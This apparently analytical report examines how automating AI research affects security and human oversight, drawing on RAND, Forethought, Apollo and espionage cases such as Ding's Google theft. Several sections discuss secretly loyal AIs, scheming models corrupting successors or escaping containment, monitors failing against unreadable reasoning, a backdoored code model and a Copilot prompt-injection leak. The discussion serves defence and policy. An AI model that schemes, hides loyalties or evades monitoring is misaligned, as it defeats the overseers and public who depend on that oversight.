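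Lermen concludes that AI systems will have to compress the work into summaries before people see it. Managers have always relied on summaries, but a director who doubts a team leader's summary can ask someone else on the team. If AI systems did both the work and the summarising, there might be nobody to ask. The director could read a random sample of the full records. A sample of 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one example of a problem that affects 1% of records, but only a 0.3% chance for a problem that affects one in 100,000. Random checks would show whether the summaries were usually accurate, but would probably miss a single act of sabotage.

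People may also stop checking. Lermen cites research on other kinds of automation in which operators checked less and less after a machine had been right a few times. False alarms from an automated monitor could have a similar effect. Monitors may also have less readable reasoning to check in future. Those that read an agent's chain of thought work only if the agent reasons there in words, and some researchers are developing models that reason in numbers no person can read. An AI researcher told to make models more efficient might adopt such a method because it worked.

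These problems could make each other worse. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes oversight as a race in which people need AI help to keep up, and AI systems keep helping only as long as people catch and correct any tendency not to cooperate. If people fall behind, they also lose the help they need to catch up. Good early monitoring could instead produce trustworthy assistants that then improve the monitoring. This is a reason to put reviewers to work early, while they can still check the tools against their own judgement.

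### Staff who can refuse or report

Leaders need other people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, or tell a journalist or a regulator. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this has always been an important check on power, and that advanced AI could remove it. They mainly worry that a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize control of a country using AI systems in place of soldiers and officials. But the argument also applies to smaller abuses inside a company. If an executive wants to use an unreleased model to spy on a rival, today some engineers will probably have to help and others may notice. If AI agents do the engineers' work and follow the executive's orders, the executive could do this without anyone else knowing.

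Automation can therefore reduce the number of people who could misuse a company's AI systems and still increase the risk of serious misuse. Suppose ten people are senior enough to order something seriously harmful, and each has a 1% chance of trying. The plan needs 20 employees, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9^20, or 12%, so the expected number of successful attempts is

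10 × 0.01 × 0.12 = 0.012.

Now suppose automation halves the number of senior people, and the plan needs only two employees. The chance that both go along is 81%, and the expected number is

5 × 0.01 × 0.81 ≈ 0.04.

The risk has more than tripled, even though there are half as many potential culprits. These numbers are made up, and real employees influence each other, so the check could be weaker than 20 independent decisions would be. The calculation also covers only misuse that needs other people's help. An engineer who can misuse a model alone is a danger with or without automation, and removing their access reduces the risk.

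Forethought is especially concerned about secret loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* defines a secretly loyal AI as one that advances the interests of a particular person or group while concealing this from others with a legitimate role, including its developer. Today, building a secret loyalty into a major model would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. A chief executive with exclusive access to automated researchers could have them do all of that work. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on in turn, until a secretly loyal model was running something important, such as a weapons system.

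Researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into models whose weights are public, and these can go undetected in audits where the auditor sees only the model's outputs, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Hiding one in a leading company's main model would be much harder if colleagues can inspect the training data and code, which is an argument for keeping those colleagues.

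The rest of Forethought's scenario is further off. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all the dangers it describes depend on AI systems far more capable than those of the time. Anthropic rated none of its research as fully autonomous in August 2026, so its leaders still need their staff. But staff could lose influence gradually, well before full automation, as plans that once needed 20 people come to need ten and then five.

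### Could something else provide the check?

AI systems could refuse some of the requests that human staff would have refused. Forethought recommends training them to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around a company's security, and logging their use inside the company. In the constitution it wrote for Claude, quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic already tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself asks, and compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

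A model that refuses such requests could be a better safeguard than employees. In the example above, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 employees refuses. A model that refused 95% of the time would be more likely to refuse than the whole group, and it would have no job to lose. But copies of one model are likely to make the same decision, whereas each employee decides separately. The leaders the model is supposed to resist also control its training. Employees at AI companies can already use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions, and an executive whose request was refused could ask for one of those.

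To keep people involved, Forethought also recommends that different human teams control different stages of development, even once AI systems can do all of it, and that several people review all the code used to build a model. Whistleblowers would have legal protection and secure channels. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that a dissent channel should resolve complaints instead of just recording them, and that employees should be able to stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

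A determined leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some, such as contract terms with a government, are hard for one person to remove, and that many people who would abuse power might do so only if the opportunity came to them without effort. The second point is a plausible guess about human nature, since a simple lock deters many thieves, though not determined ones.

 

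The recommendations conflict more directly with the case for secrecy. Forethought wants a significant number of employees, along with government officials and outside auditors, to know what a company's best models can do and how it uses them. It also warns that leaders could cite security to justify keeping the best models to themselves. The two aims are partly compatible, because an employee can know that a large training run is under way, who ordered it and what it is for without being able to copy the weights. But someone who has to check the training code for a hidden loyalty needs to see the code, and so could leak it.

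Checks outside the company may weaken too. The September paper by Chan and colleagues argues that the checks between companies, states and branches of government work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A company with a large enough lead could get around its regulators and rivals as well as its staff. If competitors quickly matched each advance, it might never gain that lead.

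### From lost oversight to loss of control

Weak oversight could also let AI systems act against the wishes of everyone at the company, including its leaders. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape the environment meant to contain it.

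Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, sets out conditions for this kind of failure in *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026). It assumes that a company uses a highly capable AI system for AI research, and that the system is misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own goals. The danger is that the system passes its misalignment on to the models it helps build. The map covers only cases in which the AI system carries out the harmful steps itself, so it excludes those in which an executive orders a secret loyalty built into a model.

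Companies already meet the first condition, and their models are moving towards the second. The third is the hardest to judge, because a scheming system would try to hide its intentions, so a company could use one without knowing. More reviewers wouldn't make a model less misaligned, but they would give the company more chances to notice the misalignment before that model trained the next. Those chances could matter, because Apollo doesn't assume that the system can do everything perfectly or without detection.

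*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Forethought's paper, notes that audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring for suspicious behaviour and protection against tampering help against both disloyal executives and disloyal models. A company that doubts its models will ever scheme therefore still has a reason to use these checks.

Chan and colleagues also give reasons why humans might keep control. AI systems could speed up safety research as well as capabilities research, and they might surpass people in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before they do so in general, which would leave more time to respond. Lermen is less hopeful about safety research, because an automated researcher can measure whether a model has become better at coding but has no comparably clear score for its honesty. Automation may therefore improve capabilities faster than it improves ways of checking them.

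## What security and AI experts judge to be the weak points

The case for cutting access depends on secrets escaping mostly through people. If thieves mainly used stolen passwords or flawed software, a company that shut 1,900 people out of its most sensitive research would lose a lot of oversight for little extra security. Known thefts from AI companies are too few to show how secrets usually escape, so much of the evidence comes from the judgement of people who protect secrets for a living or have worked as spies.

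### RAND's list of attack routes

The most detailed source is a July 2026 RAND report on algorithmic insights by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten took part remotely in their own time. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets. For each way of stealing an insight, they judged whether each of RAND's five classes of attacker could manage it and whether defences could stop it. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences, and adjusted any of the five security levels that looked too weak or too strong.

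The report lists 44 attack routes in nine categories, 38 of them from RAND's earlier report on model weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, hidden devices inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, former employees, elicitation, and training data that an adversary has altered so that a model later leaks secrets. The first five work because an insight can be small enough for a person to see, hear or remember.

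Participants consistently gave top priority to human intelligence, which is spying through people, using methods such as bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates. They also worried about employees who unwittingly reveal too much at a conference or a party. Some other routes looked feasible even for an amateur with a $1,000 budget. These include exposed passwords, badly configured systems, tampered open-source software and social engineering (tricking staff into granting access). They mostly depend on the defender making a mistake, so the attacker doesn't need much skill.

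The ratings are weaker evidence than the list. Experts answered yes or no, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If 18 of 20 experts think bribery could work, it will score near the top, even if all 18 think attackers rarely try it. The scores therefore measure agreement that an attack is feasible, not how often it happens or how much it harms the victim. The report describes the results but doesn't give each route's score, so readers can't see how far ahead human intelligence was.

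The results also depend on which experts RAND chose. Three of the 20 specialised in human intelligence attacks, and only one in AI research. Even if RAND had picked the 20 at random and 14 had agreed on something, the share of all such experts who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

A small group is better at finding attack routes than at ranking them. One person who has seen an attack succeed can add it to the list, others can point out what is missing, and RAND could then look for documented cases. There is no similar check for a probability estimate. The polls behind Dean's *Security Forecast* have the same problem. The finding on human intelligence still deserves some weight, because insights are easy to memorise.

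### What automation would do to each category

The table is an analysis of how these routes would change if AI systems took over more of the research, a question RAND did not test. It assumes that fewer people have privileged access and that AI agents do more of the work.

| RAND's category | Routes | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 7 | Mostly shrinks with the number of people who know the secrets |
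| Physical access to systems | 9 | Shrinks for laptops and screens, but not for data centres |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as hidden microphones | 9 | Shrinks where it relies on overhearing or watching people |
| Stolen credentials | 3 | Fewer staff passwords, but more keys held by agents |
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Unclear: more software to attack, but faster repairs |
| Breaking the access controls | 2 | Little change |
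| Getting around the access controls, for example through misconfiguration | 2 | Remains, and may grow if agents set up more systems |
| Supply chain attacks | 4 | Remains |
| Attacks on or through AI systems | 5 | Grows |

Two of the seven human intelligence routes don't shrink when a company cuts staff. An investor or business partner can still put pressure on the company, and the dismissals add to the number of former employees. RAND notes that former employees may not realise that something they remember is a trade secret.

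Automating AI research could reduce careless talk by more than it reduces headcount, because a researcher who once asked a colleague for help may now ask an AI agent, leaving fewer conversations to overhear. But those questions and answers are then stored as text on a server. Reviewers need these records to check what the agents did, and a thief who got hold of them would have a step-by-step explanation of the company's research.

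Fewer researchers also means fewer screens that a spy could read. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, security testers tried to read sensitive information by eye at 46 companies and succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. However, a supervisor's screen may show more than an engineer's if it displays the progress of a dozen agents at once.

Stolen credentials will remain a problem because agents need passwords and access keys too. RAND repeats an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, contain an exposed credential. If that rate applied inside a company, and agents raised its output from 1,000 changes a week to 10,000, the number of exposed credentials would rise from five or six a week to 55. The company could automatically scan every change, which might bring the number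 below its original level.

The risk of supply chain attacks depends little on headcount, since a company with 100 researchers probably relies on much the same outside software as one with 2,000. In December 2022, hackers replaced a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, with a malicious version that stole data from the machines that installed it. RAND's level 3 requires a company to review each outside component before using it. Weaker review therefore also weakens security here, because a company that no longer has anyone able to recognise a suspicious component is easier to steal from.

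Attack routes through AI systems grow because agents read more, do more and hold more permissions. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat, an AI coding assistant, leak code and access keys from other people's private projects. Anthropic researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into its code when the stated year was 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An adversary who planted similar behaviour in a company's research agents would not need to recruit an insider.

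An attacker needs only one route, so closing many of them may help less than it seems. Suppose that over some period there is a 40% chance of losing a major secret through people and, independently, a 30% chance of losing one in any other way. The total risk is

1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%.

If automation halves the risk through people to 20%, the total risk falls to 44%. If the agents also create a new risk of 15%, the total rises to 52%, which cancels more than half of the reduction. A company that removed the human risk entirely would still face the original 30%. These figures are invented, but they show why the other categories matter even if the experts were right to put human intelligence first.

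### Why insights are harder to protect than weights

At level 2 and above on RAND's security scale for model weights, a company keeps the weights off laptops, which removes many routes to theft at once. A company can't apply a similar rule to insights that researchers have to discuss. For example, a hidden microphone in a meeting room is at most a first step towards stealing weights, but it may be enough to steal a training method.

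Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily complicated and hard to carry away. Some insights can also be learned from the product, which cutting staff does not prevent. Outsiders can infer parts of a model's design from its answers and its speed, and anyone who used an early "reasoning model" (one that works through a problem at length before answering) could see the basic idea.

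RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which it illustrates with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen. She chooses training data and wants to know how another team's secret training recipe performs with different kinds of data.

| Security level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the recipe | The full recipe |
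| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | The summary and her own team's files |
| 3 | The other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but unusual requests raise an alert |
| 4 | Two people approve the request, the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her copy, and each team has its own encryption keys | The same, and even control of all her team's servers doesn't unlock the recipe |
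| 5 | The teams work in separate buildings, an office passes on her request, and staff carry the approved summary over by hand | The same, and no network connects the two teams |

From level 2 upwards, Dr. Chen works from a summary of the recipe. This may be enough for choosing data, but she can no longer check whether the recipe saves as much computing power as its inventors think, or whether it has a side effect on the model's behaviour. If her data would make the recipe fail in a way the other team didn't foresee, she won't learn that from the summary.

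Dividing secrets into compartments also limits how many people can review each one. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments can't have access to any other. If a company limited privileged access to 100 people and divided them equally among ten such compartments, only ten people could check any given secret, and nobody could check how secrets from different compartments interact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is especially difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

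The higher levels also limit how far a company can reduce its staff. Level 4 requires two or more people for access to the most sensitive insights. It also requires staff in powerful positions to take holidays and rotate duties, so that a replacement has a chance to notice anything the usual person was hiding. A compartment with a hundred agents and one human could meet neither requirement. An AI system might fill in during the holiday, but if it ran on the same model as the agents it was checking, it might miss the same things they do.

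### Working at levels 4 and 5

At level 4, researchers would work in a secure area with no Wi-Fi, leave their phones outside it, and go through a security check on the way out. They would need permission for foreign travel and would have to report relationships that an adversary could exploit. The company would review their papers and social media posts, and watch their movements and communications for unusual patterns. They could work remotely only from a few approved offices.

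Level 5 bans remote work on insights and allows discussion of them only in approved secure areas. Staff might have to live on or next to the site. Some insights would be open only to people with one country's security clearance, which would exclude many foreign researchers. Some of these measures would need government help, and suitable buildings can take years to construct and approve.

The experts disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the disruption of strong security. Some people with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for shielded, soundproofed rooms, while most of those who came from intelligence work thought them essential for defending against states. Most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was very costly.

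Automation could reduce the burden of these rules. Most of them concern things an AI agent doesn't have, such as a phone, a family or travel plans, so a company where agents did most of the work would impose them on fewer people. Level 4 forbids developers who handle sensitive insights from using AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors, but a company that builds its own models can run them on its own isolated computers. The remaining staff would still face the same restrictions, and if some quit, the company would lose a larger share of the people who understand its research.

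Some of RAND's measures would help oversight, but others could hinder it. Level 2 includes protected channels for staff who report security problems, including abuses by insiders. Level 4 includes "canary traps", in which the company gives people slightly different versions of a sensitive document so that it can trace a leak. A reviewer who received an altered training recipe might approve settings that the company wasn't using, or lose a week investigating an error that the security team had inserted.

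### How well companies protect themselves now

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a July 2025 roundtable of about fifty people from government, industry and universities. Participants thought that security at the leading AI companies lagged behind the growing strategic value of their model weights. They said many companies still protected themselves more like a university or a start-up than like an organisation with nationally sensitive technology. They also worried that a company might not discover a break-in for a long time, or might learn of it only from an outsider.

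The experts blamed incentives more than a lack of technical ability. A company pays the full cost of better security, but much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people, and it's often unclear who would be legally responsible. A company with weak incentives might automate research, keep the savings on salaries and leave the remaining staff's permissions unchanged.

The report comes from a roundtable discussion and doesn't measure any company's defences. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, organised the roundtable with the federation and helped to fund it. In mid-2025, participants thought that attackers had so far used AI mainly to improve old techniques such as phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords). Since then, AI agents have become far more capable, and companies may have tightened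 their security.

Several experts expected AI to help companies find and fix software flaws so quickly that attackers would turn to deceiving people. If that happens, reducing headcount will become more valuable, but taking 1,900 researchers off sensitive projects won't help much against phishing if they all keep accounts on the same network.

### Whether spies would still want people

Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that human spying will become more important. If so, a spy agency might still target an AI company's staff, and not only its computers, even when AI systems do the research. The article, published in the CIA's journal, advises American intelligence officers, but much of its reasoning would apply equally to a foreign service interested in an American AI company.

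Mulligan gives three main reasons why human spying will still matter. AI will make technical spying cheap for everyone, so an advantage will have to come from something rivals can't easily copy, such as a well-placed human source. AI will also produce large amounts of false information, and an insider can say what is real. Finally, if AI makes electronic messages easier to fake or intercept, it will be safer to communicate by meeting in person or leaving packages in hidden places.

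The second reason fits AI companies well. A company could have its agents write a hundred plausible but useless training recipes and store them with the real one. A thief who copied them all would have to use a lot of computing power to find the one that works, or bribe an employee who knows which it is. The decoys would make a purely technical theft less useful but give thieves more reason to target that employee.

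Mulligan concedes that the total value of human spying falls as fewer people have access to valuable information, but claims that one more human source may still be worth a lot, even if few are left to recruit. This is consistent with the expectation that attackers would spend more on each person who still had access.

AI may also make it easier to recruit insiders. Mulligan suggests that an intelligence officer could give a model a target's social media posts and other records, and get advice on what to say, which subjects to avoid and how to dress. If this makes approaches much easier to tailor, a spy agency could tailor one to each person in a group of 2,000, as it could in a group of 100. A larger share of people would be compromised at either size, but shrinking the group would increase that share by less than it otherwise would, because the agency would no longer have to choose whom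 to concentrate on. AI-assisted surveillance, however, makes recruitment harder by helping governments detect secret meetings.

AI researchers may also have unusual motives for leaking secrets, beyond money or loyalty to a country. Mulligan says many potential sources have mixed feelings about their work and worry about where AI is heading. A recruiter could tell them that another government would develop it more carefully. A company might respond by keeping such people away from its secrets. But employees who worry about the dangers of AI are probably also more likely to object when the company takes a risk, so screening them out could remove some of its best internal critics.

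### What AI researchers expect

Most of these experts know security better than they know AI research. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, conducted in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. Almost as many worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it.

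Seventeen experts expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Opinion was more divided on models that could substantially speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the circumstances. Those who expected secrecy mostly cited competition and scarce computing power, and less often security. Such secrecy would reduce outside scrutiny but not necessarily the number of insiders who could leak.

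Experts in three interviews doubted that companies could keep such an advantage to themselves, because employees change jobs, spies steal ideas and rivals make the same discoveries. A researcher who joins a competitor may take only experience, and another company may find the same method without any leak, so even perfect security would only delay the spread of some insights.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the percentages, because the 25 participants are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, specifically sought researchers who had worked on AI that improves itself, and found ten of the 25 through personal recommendations and professional contacts. The share of all those invited who agree that automation is among the most urgent risks could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of those who didn't take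 part. Field identified the themes alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions, with no second person to measure how consistent the coding was.

The participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. One proposal, from a meeting of AI scientists in Beijing, would forbid any AI system from improving itself without explicit human approval. Several participants doubted anyone could write such a rule well. A precise limit, such as a score on a test, may have little to do with the danger, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Others thought governments couldn't verify compliance without intrusive surveillance, or that a limit set too early would block useful research and one set too late would achieve nothing.

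A company could also comply with the Beijing rule by having one person approve each new training run without understanding what the agents had changed.

Almost all participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research and how it uses its models internally. Such reports need not conflict with secrecy, because a company could tell a regulator that agents wrote 90% of its training code and that people reviewed 5% of it, without revealing how the training works. But somebody would have to read the code to find out whether people reviewed that 5% competently.

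## Past cases of spies, leakers and dissenting staff

RAND's experts gave top priority to the threat of spying through people. In the best-documented theft from an AI company, an employee copied files he had permission to open. Cases like this give some idea of what access thieves had, whether their jobs required it, and whether AI could have made that access unnecessary.

### Linwei Ding at Google

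Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) states that this job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software, and the AI models they supported.

The indictment alleges that from May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal account. Within a month of his first upload, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in Shanghai. The company stated in one document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade" it.

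Google logged file transfers but discovered these uploads only in late December 2023, about 19 months after they began. Early that month, it had detected a few more uploads while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his full history only after learning that he had pitched to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. While Ding was in China, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as if he was at work.

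In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The stolen secrets covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his view that the evidence merely suggested that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison.

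The two sides disagreed about how many people could open the files. The indictment states that Google limited these secrets to employees whose work related to them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports the defence's reply that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. The guilty verdict means the jury thought Google had taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, but it doesn't settle how many employees had access. If the defence was right, Google could have removed access for nearly all of those employees in 2022 without automating any work.

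Ding himself may also have had more access than his job required. His duties included writing software for graphics processors that Google buys from another company, but the stolen files included internal specifications of a chip that Google designs itself. He might have needed some of this, but probably not all of it.

Coding agents can now write much of the software that Ding wrote, so a company would need fewer engineers like him. But the people directing the agents would still want to understand the hardware, and could copy the same documents. Automation would have prevented this theft only if Ding had been one of the people who lost access.

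### Three unproven cases

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an engineer at OpenAI. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He had no authority to enter the room or attend its meetings. OpenAI's staff found the device about two days after it was installed. According to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026), the company then used its own models to identify the device and who had planted it, and found no sign that he had taken model weights or source code.

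Prosecutors have since alleged that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets out of the country for the engineer's wife and son, as CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, not with espionage.

If the allegations against the former OpenAI engineer in Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* are true, the main thing he needed was a badge that opened the building. The article describes him as a product team engineer, so eliminating his job would have made a difference, but blocking his access to the research code would not have. Executives will still hold meetings when AI does most of the research, and those meetings may become a better target as fewer other people have valuable information.

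San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google* describes a February 2026 indictment that accuses three engineers of stealing secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies. One of them allegedly moved hundreds of Google's files to an outside messaging platform. Google detected this and cut off her access in August 2023, but she and her husband allegedly kept using the copies they already had. They also allegedly spent months photographing screens that showed confidential documents, which a log of file transfers wouldn't record.

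xAI's lawsuit against a former engineer fits the argument for automation better. The company alleges that he stole secrets about its Grok chatbot, sold millions of dollars' worth of stock and joined a competitor. Someone who builds a chatbot needs to know how it works, so narrower permissions might not have helped much, but a company that needs fewer builders has fewer people who can leave with that knowledge.

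Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that plaintiffs filed about 1,500 federal trade-secret cases in the United States in 2025, 20% more than the year before. The count covers every industry, and the increase could reflect more theft, better detection or a greater willingness to sue. Google has responded by tightening access and expects its open working environments to become "more constrained". Its engineers already do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers aren't allowed.

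### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Most of them didn't know what they were helping to make. The Soviet Union still had at least five sources inside the project:

| Source | Job | Year the public learned of him |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist who worked on the theory of the bomb | 1950 |
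| David Greenglass | Army machinist who made parts for experiments | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist who ran experiments on the bomb's design | Mid-1990s |
| George Koval | Army radiation safety officer | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army engineer who worked on the bomb's firing circuits | 2019 |

All but Koval worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, persuaded him that the scientists at Los Alamos had to discuss their problems with each other. That openness probably helped the spies, but the Soviets would have wanted sources there anyway because the design work was done there.

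Fuchs needed his access because he was helping to work out how to detonate the bomb. In 1944 the laboratory automated part of this work when it began using IBM punched-card machines for calculations that people had done by hand. This changed little for Fuchs, because someone still had to decide what to calculate and interpret the results.

Compartmentalisation also made the work slower and less safe. Richard Feynman, a physicist who supervised the group that ran the IBM machines, recalled that the army did not at first tell the technicians what their calculations were for. Once they knew, they found better methods and worked almost ten times as fast. He also recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, or that water made this more likely. After a visiting physicist noticed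 the danger, Oppenheimer sent Feynman to insist that the plant's staff learn enough to work safely. Feynman told these stories decades later and enjoyed entertaining people with them, so the tenfold figure may be exaggerated.

Koval's case shows why it's hard to exempt safety staff from limits on access. His job was to check radiation levels, which gave him a reason to go into many buildings. Safety staff have to see a lot of the work to find hazards, and that same access is useful to a spy.

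Hall leaked because he feared what would happen if only the United States had the bomb. Other scientists on the project had similar worries but didn't leak to the Soviets. Joseph Rotblat resigned in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany wasn't close to building a bomb. In July 1945, seventy scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. The petition never reached him. These scientists could object because they knew what they were building, but they had no power over how it was used.

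### The NSA's plan to automate its administrators

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to use automation to reduce the number of people with access to its secrets. Edward Snowden, who had worked there as a contractor and system administrator, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General. In August 2013, the agency's director announced that it would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work, The Fiscal Times reported.

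In *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier agreed that the best defence is to need fewer trusted people, although he thought the NSA had acted too late. The alternatives are costly. For example, requiring two people for each sensitive action can double staff costs.

In 2016, the Inspector General published an audit of the NSA's effort to reduce the number of users with privileged access. Between July and September 2013, the agency took this access away from some users and made them apply by email to get it back. Its records listed the reduction as complete, but officials couldn't give the auditors the numbers from before and after because they no longer had the spreadsheet containing the original list. Once the agency began enrolling users under a new system, the number with privileged access rose steadily and was still rising in 2016. The auditors concluded that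 the NSA had identified its privileged users but had not reduced their number.

Much the same happened with staff who could copy data to removable drives. The agency made them all reapply in early 2014, compared the number of requests with an old estimate it couldn't support, and declared that the number of authorised people had fallen. That number then grew throughout the following year.

The NSA did better at dividing its administrators into tiers, with access based on their tasks. It also made progress on requiring two people to be present for entry to its data centres, but auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. It had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users, which might have compensated for the growing number of those users. In its reply to the audit, the agency called its overall progress "a good news story" and said that its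 needs changed daily with world events.

The audit doesn't show exactly how much of the 90% plan the agency carried out. The public version blacks out the figures, privileged users may be a broader group than system administrators, and automation was not among the seven measures the auditors examined. The agency may have had fewer administrators by 2016, but it was giving privileged access to more people.

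AI agents can do far more of an administrator's work than software could in 2013, so an AI company might find such a cut easier, but managers could still hand access back. In Dean's forecast, a company goes from 2,000 people with privileged access to 300 in four months. At the NSA, the number rose over almost three years, despite a scandal and the director's public commitment to reduce it.

If automation had replaced Snowden in 2012, the NSA would probably have kept both its legitimate secrets and an unlawful programme hidden for longer. One of the programmes he revealed was the mass collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress then ended it. But the House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that most of the documents Snowden took concerned matters other than people's privacy, including military and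 intelligence programmes that foreign adversaries wanted to know about.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

Staff can influence a company without revealing any secrets if the company can't function without them. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, including Helen Toner, who later co-wrote *When AI Builds AI*.

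The revolt shows that employees had power, but they used it to overrule the people whose job was to oversee the company. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Senior staff had also helped the board to act. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, later testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Much of its evidence consisted of screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Both worked closely with Altman, which gave them access that automating research wouldn't necessarily have removed.

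The strength of the employees' threat, by contrast, depended on how many of them the company needed. If AI agents did most of the work, a walkout by 700 people would do much less damage. A company that relied on only 100 people might be unable to manage if 20 of them left, so a small group could have more influence than it would today. But the chief executive might have chosen those 100 people partly for their loyalty.

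### Disclosures about safety practices

OpenAI employees made several disclosures in 2024. In May, the news site Vox reported that the company had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had refused to sign. Within a week, OpenAI dropped the terms and began telling former employees that it wouldn't enforce them. In June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously and not to punish those who went public after internal channels had failed.

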